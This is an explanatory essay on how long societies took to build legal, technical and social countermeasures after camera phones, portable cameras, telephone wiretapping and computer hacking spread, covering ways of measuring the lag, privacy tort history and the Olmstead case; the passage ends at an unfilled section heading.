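# How long societies took to build countermeasures after surveillance and intrusion technologies spread

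## How can the delay between a technology and its countermeasures be measured?

Surveillance and intrusion technologies tend to spread before societies have worked out how to limit their misuse. Portable cameras, telephone wiretaps, computerised files and computer intrusion mostly reached large numbers of people or organisations while the law still dealt with older methods, and engineers and ordinary users were often slow to adapt too. Sociologists and lawyers have described such delays for about a century. Their estimates run from months to generations, partly because the delays really differed and partly because people measure them between different events.

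A capability is something a technology lets people do. For instance, a video doorbell lets a household record everyone who walks past. Diffusion is the spread of a capability from its first users to a large share of people or organisations, as when video doorbells spread over some years from one house on a street to most of them.

A countermeasure is anything that prevents, limits or remedies the harmful use of a capability. It may be a law, such as the ban on opening a neighbour's post, or a technical measure, such as a phone passcode, which keeps a thief from reading the messages whether or not a law forbids it. It may also be a social norm. For example, people expect each other to keep phones in their bags in a gym changing room, and others in the room will object if someone takes one out, without waiting for the police.

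### Two dates and a subtraction

The lag is the date on which a countermeasure reaches a stated coverage, minus the date on which the capability reaches a stated level of use. In symbols, let u(t) be the share of people or organisations that have the capability at time t, and let c(t) be the share of exposed people whom the countermeasure protects. Pick a level of use p and a level of coverage q. Then:

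lag(p, q) = (first date when c(t) ≥ q) − (first date when u(t) ≥ p)

Raising q can only lengthen the lag, and raising p can only shorten it. A writer can therefore get an alarming number by measuring from the invention to full protection, or a reassuring one by measuring from mass ownership to the first law on the subject, however weak. The lag is negative if the countermeasure is in place before the capability has spread as far as p.

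The length of the delay depends on the start date chosen. Economists since Joseph Schumpeter have separated invention from innovation (roughly, bringing the invention into use) and both from diffusion, and these stages can be very far apart in time. *The Conduit between Technological Change and Regulation* (Kołacz and Quintavalla, 2018) examines when rules arrived for money, windmills and data registers. People in eastern Persia were harnessing the wind thousands of years ago, so a lag measured from the invention of the windmill is too long to be useful. In Holland, drainage mills became a problem when there were so many that they pumped too much water into the shared storage basins and threatened to flood the surrounding farmland. In 1444 the water authority of Delfland was still ordering mills to run whenever there was enough wind. Regional authorities later began to issue permits, and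 in 1562 Delfland fixed a water level for the basin. For modern wind turbines, which the Dutch government promoted from the 1970s, the first environmental rules came within a few years. In both periods the rules followed widespread use rather than invention, which is a good reason to measure the delay from some level of use.

First sale is the easiest start date to find because it was usually recorded, but a product may have only a few hundred owners at that point. Mass ownership is closer to what matters, which is how likely an ordinary person is to encounter someone who has the technology. However, it has no single date and often no good statistics.

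End dates have the same problem. The first response is the earliest countermeasure of a given kind, however narrow or weak. Effective coverage begins when a countermeasure protects more than half of the people exposed (q > 1/2). A legislature can produce a first response in an afternoon, but effective coverage may require dozens of other legislatures to pass similar laws, courts to interpret the law broadly, police to enforce it, or a few hundred million people to replace their old devices. Norms are the hardest countermeasures to date because nobody enacts them.

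### The camera phone

The camera phone shows how much these choices matter. Kyocera sold a phone with a colour camera in Japan in May 1999. *Cell Phone Equipped with Digital Still Camera, J-SH04 (Sharp)*, a page from the Japanese semiconductor history project SHMJ, reports that phones of that generation did badly because they were poor at sending pictures. The model that caught on was Sharp's J-SH04. According to *On This Day* (2021), from J-Phone's successor SoftBank, the operator J-Phone launched it on 1 November 2000 with a 110,000-pixel camera and a service for attaching photos to messages. Other Japanese operators soon copied both.

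Even the November 2000 launch was small. Japan's two largest operators had turned the phone down, and Mobile Phone Museum's *J-Phone* puts J-Phone's first order at 10,000 handsets, of which only 2,000 had the camera. Those sold out within two weeks. That was roughly one camera phone for every 60,000 people in a country of about 127 million. November 2000 is a good date for when camera phones found a market, but hardly anyone in Japan was yet at risk of being photographed by a stranger's phone.

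The measured delay also depends on which countermeasure marks its end. In 2004 South Korea adopted a rule that phones sold there must make a shutter noise with every picture, even in silent mode. That December, the United States enacted the Video Voyeurism Prevention Act, which makes it a crime to photograph someone's private areas without consent where that person could reasonably expect privacy. England made "upskirting", photographing under a person's clothes without consent, a specific offence in April 2019. Counting in calendar years from 2000, the lag is 4 years for South Korea and the United States and 19 for England.

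These figures are all correct, but they measure different things. The American Act applies only in places under federal jurisdiction, such as military bases and federal buildings, so for most Americans it was a first response that left most of their protection to state law. The Korean rule reached further because phones had to make the warning sound automatically. Its protection is still limited, because some apps take silent pictures and the sound helps only a victim close enough to hear it.

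England is the most instructive of the three because its delay can be measured in two ways. A general voyeurism offence took effect there in 2004, but it covered only people engaged in a private act, such as undressing at home, so it did not protect a woman on an escalator. The delay was therefore 4 years if measured to England's first response, and 19 years if measured to the law that closed this gap.

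Changing the start date widens the range further. If the count starts with Kyocera's 1999 phone, the lags become 5 and 20 years. Camera phones reached the mass market in the United States some years later than in Japan, in about 2004, and a count from that date gives a lag of less than a year for the federal Act. A single figure for "the camera phone lag" is therefore close to meaningless without its start and end dates.

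### Cultural lag, Collingridge's dilemma and the pacing problem

The sociologist William Ogburn gave the delay its best-known name, "cultural lag", in 1922. He hypothesized that material things such as machines and factories often change first, and that the laws and customs people use to adjust to them change later, with a period of maladjustment in between.

Ogburn's most fully worked-out case was compensation for industrial accidents in the United States. Under the old common law, an injured worker had to sue the employer and prove negligence, a rule better suited to farms than to railways. Ogburn had good records for the end of the lag, which he dated to about 1915, since five states had compensation acts in force at the beginning of 1912 and forty by 1920. The start was harder to date because nobody had counted the accidents of the mid-nineteenth century. He therefore applied the death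 rate of the 1910s, roughly one a year for every thousand men in industrial work, to the 3.5 million men doing such work in 1870. This gave about 3,500 deaths a year, which he thought was plenty to justify a compensation law. He placed the change in conditions between 1850 and 1870, and the lag at about half a century.

The arithmetic is careful, but Ogburn's start date is a judgement about when the law ought to have changed. Osborne's *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist* criticises the hypothesis for its way of turning concepts into measurements and its selective choice of cases, among other things. The historical study *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* argues that the idea lasted because it let social scientists take sides on social issues while appearing to measure something objectively. That seems to me a fair criticism of Ogburn's start date.

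 A start date that refers to a level of use avoids the "ought", although somebody still has to choose the level.

Ogburn treated the lag as a maladjustment to shorten. David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) gave a reason why some of it may be unavoidable. People can easily change a technology early in its life, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it is entrenched, and changing it is slow and expensive. Evgeny Morozov, in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), quotes Collingridge on the first half of this problem: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Collingridge's example was the car, whose design was still easy to alter in 1908, when nobody could have predicted leaded petrol or smog.

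Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objects that ignorance of a technology's consequences comes in degrees. The consequences of the electric car in 1990 were much easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908, because people had eighty years of experience with cars. If Croy is right, a society should need less time to learn about a new device that extends a familiar capability, and a long lag is then harder to excuse. Regulators also wait on purpose, according to Margan in *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, until a technology has proved that it will survive in the market, since early rules may stifle it or regulate something that soon disappears. A long lag therefore does not by itself prove negligence.

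The worry that technology is pulling further ahead of the law has more recently been called the "pacing problem". Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011) collected the case for it in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. Marchant argues that lawmakers write rules for a fixed picture of a technology that keeps changing, and that legislatures, agencies and courts have themselves become slower. His evidence that the law was falling behind was mostly examples and expert opinion, which is weaker than a measured trend. But his first point matters for measuring lags. According to the book's introduction, privacy rules often fail because the practices they describe have already changed, so a law that achieved effective coverage on a given date may no longer provide it ten years later.

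### Gwern's estimates

Very few people have tried to compare the delay in years across several technologies. *Regulatory lags for New Technology* (2013), a set of notes by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, attempts this with the aim of understanding how quickly governments could react to AI. Gwern looked for existing data and found mostly studies of industries that were already heavily regulated, such as insurance and utilities.

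Regulatory delay is the time between a technology becoming feasible and authorities taking an action required before anyone may use it, such as approving a new drug. Regulatory lag is the time between a technology becoming feasible and authorities making rules in response to its use. Most software needs no prior approval, so it is subject to regulatory lag rather than regulatory delay.

Gwern's estimates were about 30 years for computer hacking, more than 5 for high-frequency trading (computers buying and selling shares in fractions of a second) and more than 6 for self-driving cars. The notes present these openly as the author's own attempts. The dates they mention would support quite different figures, as simple subtraction shows:

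| Case | Estimate in the notes | A shorter interval from the same dates | A longer interval from the same dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | About 30 years | About 15 years: "blue boxes" for free phone calls on sale in 1971, US federal computer crime law in the mid-1980s | About 30 years: discovery of blue-boxing in the mid-1960s, Julian Assange's fine for hacking in 1995 |
| High-frequency trading | More than 5 years | 5 weeks: the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, new US trading halts on 10 June | At least 15 years: feasible in 1998, no US statute by 2013 |
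| Self-driving cars | More than 6 years | 6 years: several vehicles finish the DARPA desert race in 2005, Nevada passes a law in 2011 | At least 8 years: the same race, liability still unsettled in 2013 |

Estimates of the delay vary most for high-speed trading, from five weeks to fifteen years and counting. The five-week figure counts from a trigger event, meaning a scandal, ruling or attack that a burst of countermeasures follows. In that time, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, required exchanges to pause trading for five minutes in any covered share whose price moved at least 10 per cent within five minutes. The rule applied only to shares in certain indexes and some related products, and it dealt with sudden price swings more than with high-speed trading itself. The five-week figure holds only if the rule counts as a countermeasure to high-speed trading,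 and reasonable people could disagree about that.

Self-driving cars raise a different difficulty. Nevada acted at Google's urging, and its law required the state's motor vehicle department to write rules for testing and licensing the cars. That looks at least as much like permission as a reaction to harm, so some of those six years may count as delay by Gwern's own definitions. The notes still give a useful order of magnitude, since the legislatures in the three cases took years to act outside an emergency.

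### Few cases, famous cases and unfinished cases

Three technologies are a small sample, and the wider literature adds few more. Ogburn measured one case in detail and sketched others. Kołacz and Quintavalla describe their own three as a limited selection meant as a starting point for further research. With so few cases, an average lag has almost no statistical meaning, and one unusual case can shift it by decades.

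How cases are selected is a bigger problem than how few there are. A technology gets into the literature because people fought over it, usually because existing law had failed. Where an old statute already covered the new device, or a manufacturer fixed a flaw before many people noticed, there was no campaign or new act, and so no date to record. England's upskirting law is well known because it filled a gap in existing law. Selecting cases this way makes countermeasures look slower than they were.

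Unfinished cases distort the picture the other way. A list of completed lags leaves out technologies that still have no effective countermeasure. Statisticians call these cases censored, meaning that the lag is known only to be longer than the time elapsed so far. Suppose that five technologies spread at the same moment thirty years ago, that three of them met effective countermeasures after 5, 10 and 15 years, and that two still have none. The completed cases average 10 years, but the true average for all five is at least 18. The median for all five is 15 years however long the last two take, because their lags are already longer than the other three.

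Gwern's figure of "more than 5 years" for high-frequency trading is censored in this sense, and "more than" correctly marks it as a lower bound. Selection and censoring bias the estimated delay in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out, since nobody has counted either the countermeasures that succeeded quietly or the technologies that still have none.

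## How long did the law take to answer the portable camera?

Camera phones revived a dispute that began in the late 1880s, when the manufacturer George Eastman started selling a camera that almost anybody could carry and use. American lawmakers and judges produced their first lasting response about fifteen years later, and it dealt mainly with the use of people's faces in advertisements. They have never given people a general right to stop strangers photographing them in the street, so the law's response is still incomplete.

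### Cheaper cameras and faster film

For the first few decades of photography, subjects usually had to cooperate. Sitters for the earliest portraits, around 1840, had to stay still for minutes. In the 1850s and 1860s, photographers had to expose and develop their glass plates before the coating dried, so anyone working outdoors brought a darkroom.

Dry plates, which came into general use around 1880, cut the exposure in good light to a fraction of a second. These "instantaneous photographs" soon worried lawyers, because a passer-by no longer had to stand still for one or even know about it. Eastman then replaced the glass plate with a roll of flexible film. His first Kodak, in 1888, was a hand-held box with enough film for a hundred pictures, and its owner posted the whole camera back to the factory for developing.

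Over the same years, newspapers adopted halftone printing, which breaks a photograph into dots of different sizes so that a press can print it alongside the type. Before halftone, an engraver had to redraw the picture by hand. With it, a photograph of a stranger could reach tens of thousands of homes within days.

*Does Technology Drive Law* (Jones, 2017) reports that the 1888 Kodak cost $25, more than two weeks' wages for a factory worker, and that the company charged another $10 to develop each hundred pictures. The Pocket Kodak of 1895 cost $5. The Brownie, a cardboard box camera that Eastman's company marketed largely to children, cost $1 when it came out in February 1900.

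Smithsonian magazine's *How the Rise of the Camera Launched a Fight* reports that Kodak had sold 1.2 million cameras by 1905. That is roughly one for every 70 Americans. The article also reports that nearly a third of the population had taken up photography. This is hard to believe, even allowing for shared cameras and rival makers, because it would mean more than twenty photographers for every Kodak sold.

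The lag can therefore be counted from 1888, when the portable camera first went on sale, or from 1900, when most households could afford one. Neither date reflects the danger very well, because one photographer who sold a picture to a newspaper or an advertiser could expose someone to a whole city, even when few people owned cameras.

### "Kodak fiends"

Social norms changed faster than laws. Newspapers warned their readers to "beware the Kodak", and people called the keenest amateurs "Kodak fiends". At least one seaside resort posted a notice forbidding Kodaks on the beach, and the Washington Monument banned cameras for a time. Smithsonian magazine repeats a New York Times report that Reginald Vanderbilt, of the railway family, horsewhipped a man he accused of photographing him without permission.

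Older laws already covered a few of the worst abuses. In 1888, the year the Kodak went on sale, the anti-obscenity campaigner Anthony Comstock arrested an amateur photographer under existing obscenity law for selling pictures of women's heads pasted onto other women's naked bodies.

The complaint about publication had a solid basis. Smithsonian magazine notes that newspapers paid twice as much for pictures of famous people taken without their knowledge as for studio portraits. A resort could throw out a guest who broke its rules, but etiquette did little to restrain photographers who earned more by ignoring it. Other fears were less well founded. In 1896 a trade journal, *The Electrical Age*, reported one writer's fear of an "X-ray Kodak fiend" who would watch families through brick walls, and some later writers treat the whole episode as a privacy panic.

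### What Warren and Brandeis proposed

In June 1890 the actress Marion Manola asked a New York court to stop her company's manager and a photographer from using a picture of her in tights. She said they had taken it by flashlight from a theatre box, without her consent. The court's order settled very little because it was temporary and the court had heard only her side.

Two Boston lawyers, Samuel Warren and the future Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis, mentioned her case that December in *The Right to Privacy*, the article from which American privacy law descends. They wanted a remedy that judges could grant without waiting for a legislature, so they had to show that the common law, the body of rules that judges build up case by case, already contained one.

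Newspapers did most of the damage, so libel was the obvious law to apply, but it covered only statements that lowered a person in the eyes of others. If a newspaper reports that a shy man has a speech impediment, he may be miserable without anybody thinking less of him. American law gave no compensation for hurt feelings when the act that caused them was otherwise lawful.

In *Pollard v. Photographic Company* (1888), an English court stopped a photographer from exhibiting and selling copies of a woman's portrait because he had broken an unspoken term of their contract. During the argument, the judge asked what would happen if someone had taken the negative "on the sly". Her own lawyer conceded that there would then be no contract to enforce. Warren and Brandeis saw that the new cameras had made this exception an everyday possibility, since a stranger with a Kodak could take a photograph without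 any agreement. They argued that protection therefore had to come from tort law, which lets people sue over certain wrongs even when they have no contract.

The main argument came from the law on unpublished writing and art. Copyright statutes secured an author's profits from publication, which didn't help someone who wanted to prevent publication. But judges also let the writer of a letter or diary forbid others to publish it, even if it was dull and worthless. In *Prince Albert v. Strange* (1849), an English court protected etchings that Queen Victoria and Prince Albert had made for their own amusement, and even blocked a catalogue describing them.

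Warren and Brandeis argued that property could not explain such rulings. If a man noted in his diary that he did not dine with his wife, the law would stop other people from publishing that fact in any words, even though it has no literary merit or market price. They concluded that judges had been protecting an "inviolate personality" and calling it property. If so, the same principle already covered a person's face, conversation and home life.

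The proposed right would let private people sue for damages if their portraits or private affairs were published, and in a few cases obtain an injunction. Publishers could not defend themselves by showing that the material was true or that they meant no harm. The right would not cover matters of public interest, reports of courts and legislatures, or anything published with the person's consent. It would usually not cover spoken gossip either.

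The law professor Harry Kalven later objected, in *Privacy in Tort Law* (1966), that *The Right to Privacy* had chosen its precedents selectively. The common law in 1890 was inconsistent about emotional harm, so the same method could easily support rights that did not exist. For example, an Illinois court had upheld a $1,000 judgment against a man who spat on his opponent in a courtroom. One could equally well derive from that a general right to sue over insults, which American law did not recognise. The objection is strong as legal logic but matters less for the history, because the 1890 article gave judges who wanted a remedy a respectable way to reach one.

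The proposal also left a gap that still exists. The right covered only publication, so a stranger who photographed a woman on a beach and kept the print in an album would not have been liable to her.

### The flour advertisement

California's legislature passed the first and broadest law in 1899. It banned printing the portrait of any living Californian in newspapers, books or posters without written consent, except for public officials and convicted criminals. Richards and Solove (2010) call the act short-lived and ineffective in *Prosser's Privacy Law*, and California repealed it in 1915.

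The case that produced a lasting law began when a teenager named Abigail Roberson saw her face on a neighbour's bag of flour. The Franklin Mills company had distributed about 25,000 prints of her portrait, captioned "Flour of the Family". She sued for an injunction and $15,000, according to *John Clinton Gray*, the Historical Society of the New York Courts' biography of one of the judges.

In 1902 New York's highest court rejected her claim by four votes to three. Chief Judge Alton Parker found no right to privacy in the common law. He noted that the picture did not libel her either, since it was a good likeness that others might take as a compliment. He feared a flood of lawsuits and suggested that the legislature could forbid such advertising. Gray dissented, pointing out that instantaneous photography had made it possible to take people's pictures against their will.

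The ruling triggered a new law. *A Historical Retrospective on New York's Right of Publicity Law* quotes the New York Times attacking the advertisers' "savage and horrible practice" that August. In its next session the legislature banned the use of a living person's name, portrait or picture for advertising or trade without written consent. The act passed in 1903, less than a year after the ruling, but New York had done nothing comparable about the Kodak in the previous fifteen years.

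The act was also narrow. In the New York Supreme Court case *Moser v. Press Publishing Co* (1908), a publisher disputed whether the act applied to newspapers. New York's courts later interpreted "trade" in a way that excluded most news photographs.

Georgia reached a similar result without a statute. In *Pavesich v. New England Life Insurance Co* (1905), the Supreme Court of Georgia held that Paolo Pavesich could sue for invasion of privacy after he found his picture in an Atlanta newspaper, presented as that of a satisfied insurance customer. He had never bought a policy from the company. The decision made Georgia the first state whose highest court clearly recognised a right to privacy.

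Richards and Solove point out that these cases were far from what Warren and Brandeis had in mind, newspapers prying into family life. They were not really about snapshots either. Pavesich sued the photographer along with the insurance company, and the typical advertiser bought its portraits from a studio. In 1904, for example, an Iowa photographer sold the negatives of Elizabeth Peck, a widow who did not drink, to a whiskey company, which presented her as a nurse who recommended its product. Libel law covered this, and the US Supreme Court allowed her suit to proceed in 1909 because the advertisement might well damage her standing among respectable people. Libel law did not help Roberson, because the flour company had portrayed her favorably.

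### Sixty years of state courts

Recognition then spread one state at a time. Kalven reports that the number of states accepting the right rose from eight to thirty-one between the first and third editions of William Prosser's treatise on torts, in 1941 and 1964. Other counts for the early date are higher. Richards and Solove list twelve states whose courts had recognised it by 1940 and two, New York and Utah, that had done so by statute. The historian Samantha Barbas, in Legal History Blog's *Privacy and Public Image* (2015), counts fifteen jurisdictions. People evidently disagreed about what counted as recognition. Richards and Solove's list includes Illinois, but Kalven dates the right there to a 1952 case against a dog-food company.

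Counting states is a poor way to measure coverage, because some have far more people than others. The fourteen states on Richards and Solove's list and the District of Columbia held about 64 million of the country's 132 million people in 1940, which is just under half, or about 43 per cent without Illinois. By 1964 Prosser counted thirty-one states and the District that recognized a right to privacy under the common law, and four more states that did so by statute, together well over half the country. Formal recognition therefore reached most Americans between 1940 and 1964, several decades after the Brownie.

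In 1960, after reviewing more than 300 cases, Prosser concluded that the right to privacy was four separate torts. The first covers intrusion into someone's seclusion, such as photographing them through a bedroom window. The second covers publicising embarrassing private facts, the third covers publicity that puts a person in a false light, and the fourth covers appropriating a name or likeness, as the flour company did.

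Prosser was also the chief drafter of the American Law Institute's *Restatement*, an unofficial summary of the law that judges follow closely. The 1977 edition adopted his scheme, and Richards and Solove find that most courts have copied its wording almost exactly. They blame Prosser for stopping the law from developing, because American courts have created no new privacy torts since his death in 1972.

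Minnesota was among the last states to recognise the privacy torts, accepting three of the four only in 1998. Two women had sued after sending a roll of holiday film to Wal-Mart for developing. They said an employee had kept a print showing them naked in the shower and that it had circulated locally. Eastman's customers had been handing undeveloped pictures to strangers since 1888, so Minnesotans waited 110 years for a clear right to sue over this risk.

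### Being photographed in public

None of the four torts normally helps someone whom a stranger photographs in the street. Intrusion requires what the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Second, Torts, § 652* (1977) calls "solitude or seclusion", and its drafters comment that a person walking on a public road has none. The tort covers looking through upstairs windows with binoculars, even if the watcher publishes nothing. It therefore fills the gap that Warren and Brandeis left, where it applies, but for a long time courts had little occasion to use it. In 1966 Kalven could find less than a handful of intrusion cases without a trespass.

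A disclosure claim requires private facts, and a person's appearance on a pavement is not private. An appropriation claim usually requires that the picture be used in advertising or something similar. A false light claim requires a misleading impression, so an accurate picture does not qualify.

Some people sued over street pictures. Barbas describes an elderly street vendor in New York who objected to six seconds of newsreel in which she thought she looked foolish. In 1929 Lillian Jones sued a Louisville newspaper for printing her photograph with an accurate report that she had fought the men who stabbed her husband to death. Kentucky had recognised the right to privacy two years earlier, but Jones lost because the attack was news.

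Judges had a serious reason for refusing such claims. In *Themo v. New England Newspaper* (1940), people sued a newspaper that had photographed them talking to a police captain. The highest court of Massachusetts reasoned that if everyone could veto such pictures, no newspaper could lawfully print a photograph of a parade. The US Supreme Court has since added constitutional limits. In 1967 it made false-light suits over matters of public interest much harder to win, and in 1975 it barred claims over true facts taken from public court records.

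In one exception, the Supreme Court of Alabama in 1964 upheld damages for a woman whom a newspaper had photographed at a county fair as a jet of air lifted her dress. Being in public did not mean that she had agreed to show her underwear to the paper's readers. The harm was similar to the one that upskirting laws addressed in the 2000s, which suggests that some American courts could have dealt with upskirting without a new law.

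While running for president in 1904, Alton Parker complained that he wanted to put his hands in his pockets without fear of "some fellow with a camera". Roberson replied publicly that he had no such right under his own ruling.

The complaint has hardly changed since. Lake (2014) compares a woman's protest in the *Ladies' Home Journal* more than a century ago with a petition asking a Brisbane street photographer to stop taking unwanted pictures. Barbas thinks such pictures count as serious injuries only in a culture that makes people feel possessive about their images. That may explain why the lawsuits began when they did, but it does not settle whether the people who sued were wrong to mind. The better argument against a general ban is that it would harm journalism.

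### France, Germany and Britain

French courts acted before the Kodak existed. The sister of the actress Rachel had commissioned a deathbed photograph of her for private use, and a drawing based on it went on sale. In 1858 a Paris court ordered the drawing seized and held that nobody could publish a dying or dead person's features without the family's consent. In 1867 the novelist Alexandre Dumas sued over photographs of himself with his mistress. He admitted that he had sold the rights to the photographer, but Jones recounts that the court held he could withdraw his consent to protect his dignity. French judges built these rulings into a general right to privacy in the 1950s and 1960s, and parliament wrote it into the civil code in 1970.

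Germany's law grew out of a break-in in July 1898, when two photographers got into the room where Otto von Bismarck had died hours earlier and photographed his body by flashlight. Germany's highest court ruled for his children in December 1899. It had no law of images to apply, so it reasoned that the men could not keep what they had gained by trespassing. A 1907 statute filled that gap. It requires the consent of the person in a portrait before anyone distributes or publicly displays it, with exceptions for public figures and events, crowds, and people who merely happen to be in a view. The statute is much broader than New York's act because it does not depend on advertising, but it too controls what happens to a picture after somebody has taken it.

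Britain had the same cameras but did very little in response. After the *Pollard* ruling of 1888, English judges continued to rely on breach of confidence, which for most of the following century required some relationship between the parties. The weakness became obvious in 1990, when a reporter and a photographer from the *Sunday Sport* walked into the hospital room of the actor Gorden Kaye, who was recovering from brain surgery, and photographed him. The Court of Appeal held that English law contained no right to privacy. It could only stop the newspaper from falsely claiming that he had agreed to an interview, a weaker remedy than Bismarck's heirs had won ninety years earlier.

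The Human Rights Act 1998 then gave British judges a reason to go further. In *Campbell v. MGN* (2004), the House of Lords ruled by three to two for the model Naomi Campbell, whom the *Daily Mirror* had photographed outside a Narcotics Anonymous meeting. The judges extended breach of confidence to cover the misuse of private information, even where the two sides had no earlier relationship. The picture was taken in a public street, but it revealed something about her treatment. Baroness Hale, one of the judges, said there would be nothing essentially private about a picture of Campbell popping out for milk.

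### Counting from 1888 and from 1900

The table gives the lags in calendar years. The start dates are American, so they are only approximate for Europe, although Eastman was soon selling the same cameras there.

| Response | Year | Years from the first Kodak (1888) | Years from the Brownie (1900) |
|---|---|---|---|
| French court protects Rachel's family | 1858 | −30 | −42 |
| California restricts printed portraits (repealed 1915) | 1899 | 11 | −1 |
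| New York bans unauthorised advertising use | 1903 | 15 | 3 |
| Georgia recognises a right to privacy in *Pavesich* | 1905 | 17 | 5 |
| Germany requires consent to publish portraits | 1907 | 19 | 7 |
| Recognition reaches most Americans | 1940–1964 | 52–76 | 40–64 |
| *Restatement* adopts the four torts | 1977 | 89 | 77 |
| House of Lords decides *Campbell* | 2004 | 116 | 104 |
| General American right against photography in public | None by 2026 | More than 138 | More than 126 |

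Moving the start from 1888 to 1900 takes twelve years off every figure. This cuts New York's delay from fifteen years to a fairly prompt three, but makes little difference to Britain's. For the United States, the choice of harm matters more than the choice of start date. If the harm is advertisers using people's photographs, New York can be said to have dealt with it soon after cameras became cheap. The lag for photography by strangers in the street has not ended and may never end, because American courts have mostly decided not to close this gap.

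### Did the camera drive the law?

Jones thinks calculations like these wrongly assume a sequence in which a device arrives, old law fails and new law follows. Jones is criticizing "technological exceptionalism", the view that some inventions are so different that they force systematic changes in the law. If cameras were exceptional in this sense, Jones argues, the same sequence should appear wherever people used them, but France acted early and Britain late. Warren and Brandeis wrote while Kodak photography was still an expensive hobby, and they blamed a gossiping press as well as the camera.

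Jones is right about the press, and the early lawsuits support the point more strongly than Jones does. Roberson and Pavesich were harmed by cheap reproduction and by advertisers who wanted faces, and both cases could have happened if Eastman had never sold a Kodak. Nobody doubts that newspapers were the main target of the 1890 article, though Richards and Solove note that later scholars have disproved one story of its origin. Kalven, following Prosser, had traced the article to Warren's irritation at the coverage of his daughter's wedding.

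The point about timing is weaker. Jones puts mass ownership about twenty years after the article, although the one-dollar Brownie appeared ten years after it. More importantly, the article was only a proposal, and the first lasting American rules came in 1903 and 1905, after the Brownie. The article does show that two well-informed lawyers could see the problem coming, which helps in judging how much of a lag is due to ignorance.

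The comparison between countries shows that the camera did not dictate the timing or content of the law, but it does not show that the camera had no effect. Cars likewise led countries to adopt different speed limits at different times. The French rulings of 1858 and 1867 also dealt with portraits made by photographers whom the subjects or their families had let in, so they are weak evidence of how judges would treat a picture taken in secret. Germany is a better test because two intruders with a portable camera and a flash exposed a gap in the law there, which parliament filled within nine years.

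Jones is therefore right that knowing when a device spread is not enough to predict when the law will change. In New York and Germany, the law changed after a scandal with a sympathetic victim and a court that had to admit it had no suitable rule. Britain had a similar scandal in 1990, but its Parliament passed no privacy statute in response.

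## Why did telephone users wait so long for effective wiretapping law?

American law dealt with wiretapping before anyone owned a telephone. California banned the interception of telegraph messages in 1862, just after the Pacific Telegraph Company reached the West Coast, as the historian Brian Hochman recounts in Smithsonian Magazine's *A Brief History of Surveillance in America*. In 1864 the first person was convicted of the crime, a stockbroker, D. C. Williams, who had listened in on companies' telegraph lines and sold what he heard to stock traders.

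Telephone users waited much longer for comparable protection. More than half of the American states had banned the interception of messages by 1928, but the police kept tapping telephones for another forty years, often with the telephone company's help. Congress brought most of this tapping under control in 1968. The British Parliament passed its first statute on wiretapping in 1985.

### From three telephones to most American homes

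The U.S. Census Bureau counts three telephones in the United States in 1876, the year Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone, and 167,000 a decade later. Its table *Selected Communications Media* (2003) gives the share of households with telephone service from 1920 onward.

| Year | Telephones in the United States |
|---|---|
| 1876 | 3 |
| 1886 | 167,000 |
| 1900 | About 1.4 million |
| 1910 | About 7.6 million |
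| 1920 | In 35.0% of households |
| 1930 | In 40.9% of households |
| 1940 | In 36.9% of households |
| 1950 | In 61.8% of households |
| 1960 | In 78.3% of households |
| 1970 | In 90.5% of households |

The share fell to 31.3 per cent in 1933, during the Depression, and did not pass half until 1946, when it reached 51.4 per cent.

Early subscribers had little privacy because an operator connected every call and could listen to it, and many households shared a party line with their neighbours. Reason's *In The Listeners, Brian Hochman Details History of Eavesdropping* notes that this made legislation hard, because so many people had a good reason to listen or overheard calls by accident. Lawmakers could still forbid outsiders to tap the wires. Illinois outlawed telephone tapping in 1895, and California extended its telegraph law to telephones in 1905.

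The earliest known police taps also date from 1895. According to the historian Thomas Jepsen, New York's police tapped secretly and with the full cooperation of the New York Telephone Company, so they could listen to any call in the city. The practice became a public scandal in 1916. By then, according to The New Republic's review of Hochman's book *The Listeners*, the police were tapping hundreds of telephones a year to track criminals and suppress labour activism. A legislative committee recommended that the state restrain the police and prosecute William Burns, a famous private detective accused of helping them tap a law firm. Burns paid a $100 fine, and five years later he became head of the federal bureau that is now the FBI.

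### *Olmstead* and the bootlegger's telephones

By 1928 most Americans lived in states with laws against wiretapping. A footnote to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Olmstead v. United States* (1928) lists 26 of the 48 states as making it a crime to intercept messages sent by telegraph, telephone or both. Those states held about 54 per cent of the population at the 1930 census. But the case showed that such laws gave people little protection against wiretapping by the police.

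Roy Olmstead ran a bootlegging business in Seattle during Prohibition. It employed at least fifty people, took orders by telephone and sold $176,000 of liquor in a bad month. Federal agents tapped its lines in the basement of its office building and in the streets near the conspirators' houses. They listened for almost five months and produced 775 typed pages of notes. Washington State had made such interception a misdemeanour in 1909, so the agents broke state law to gather their evidence.

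Olmstead argued that the tapping violated the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, but he lost by five votes to four. Chief Justice William Howard Taft read the amendment as protecting material things (a person's body, house, papers and belongings), and the agents had not entered a house or taken an object. Earlier rulings protected sealed letters, but Taft thought letters were different because they were physical objects in the care of a government post office. A person who installs a telephone, he wrote, "intends to project his voice to those quite outside". He considered the wires beyond the house no more part of it than the roads they ran along.

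Taft also had to explain why a federal court should accept evidence that officers had obtained by breaking state law. He said that courts traditionally admitted relevant evidence no matter how it was obtained, and that a state could not write the rules of evidence for federal trials. Congress, he added, could pass a law to keep intercepted calls out of those trials.

Louis Brandeis, by then a Supreme Court justice, dissented and again invoked the "right to be let alone" that he and Warren had written about in 1890. He thought tapping was worse than opening letters because it exposed both people on the line, whatever they discussed, and everyone else who called either of them. He also warned that the government might one day be able to reproduce papers in court without removing them from secret drawers. Apart from the constitutional question, he argued that judges should not help the government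 benefit from its own officers' crimes. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes agreed on that point and called the tapping "dirty business". Another dissenter, Harlan Fiske Stone, had banned wiretapping at the Justice Department as Attorney General in 1924.

The telephone companies had warned the Court in a brief that making wiretapping a crime would not be enough if judges still accepted the evidence, and they turned out to be right over the next forty years.

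### Section 605 and the word "and"

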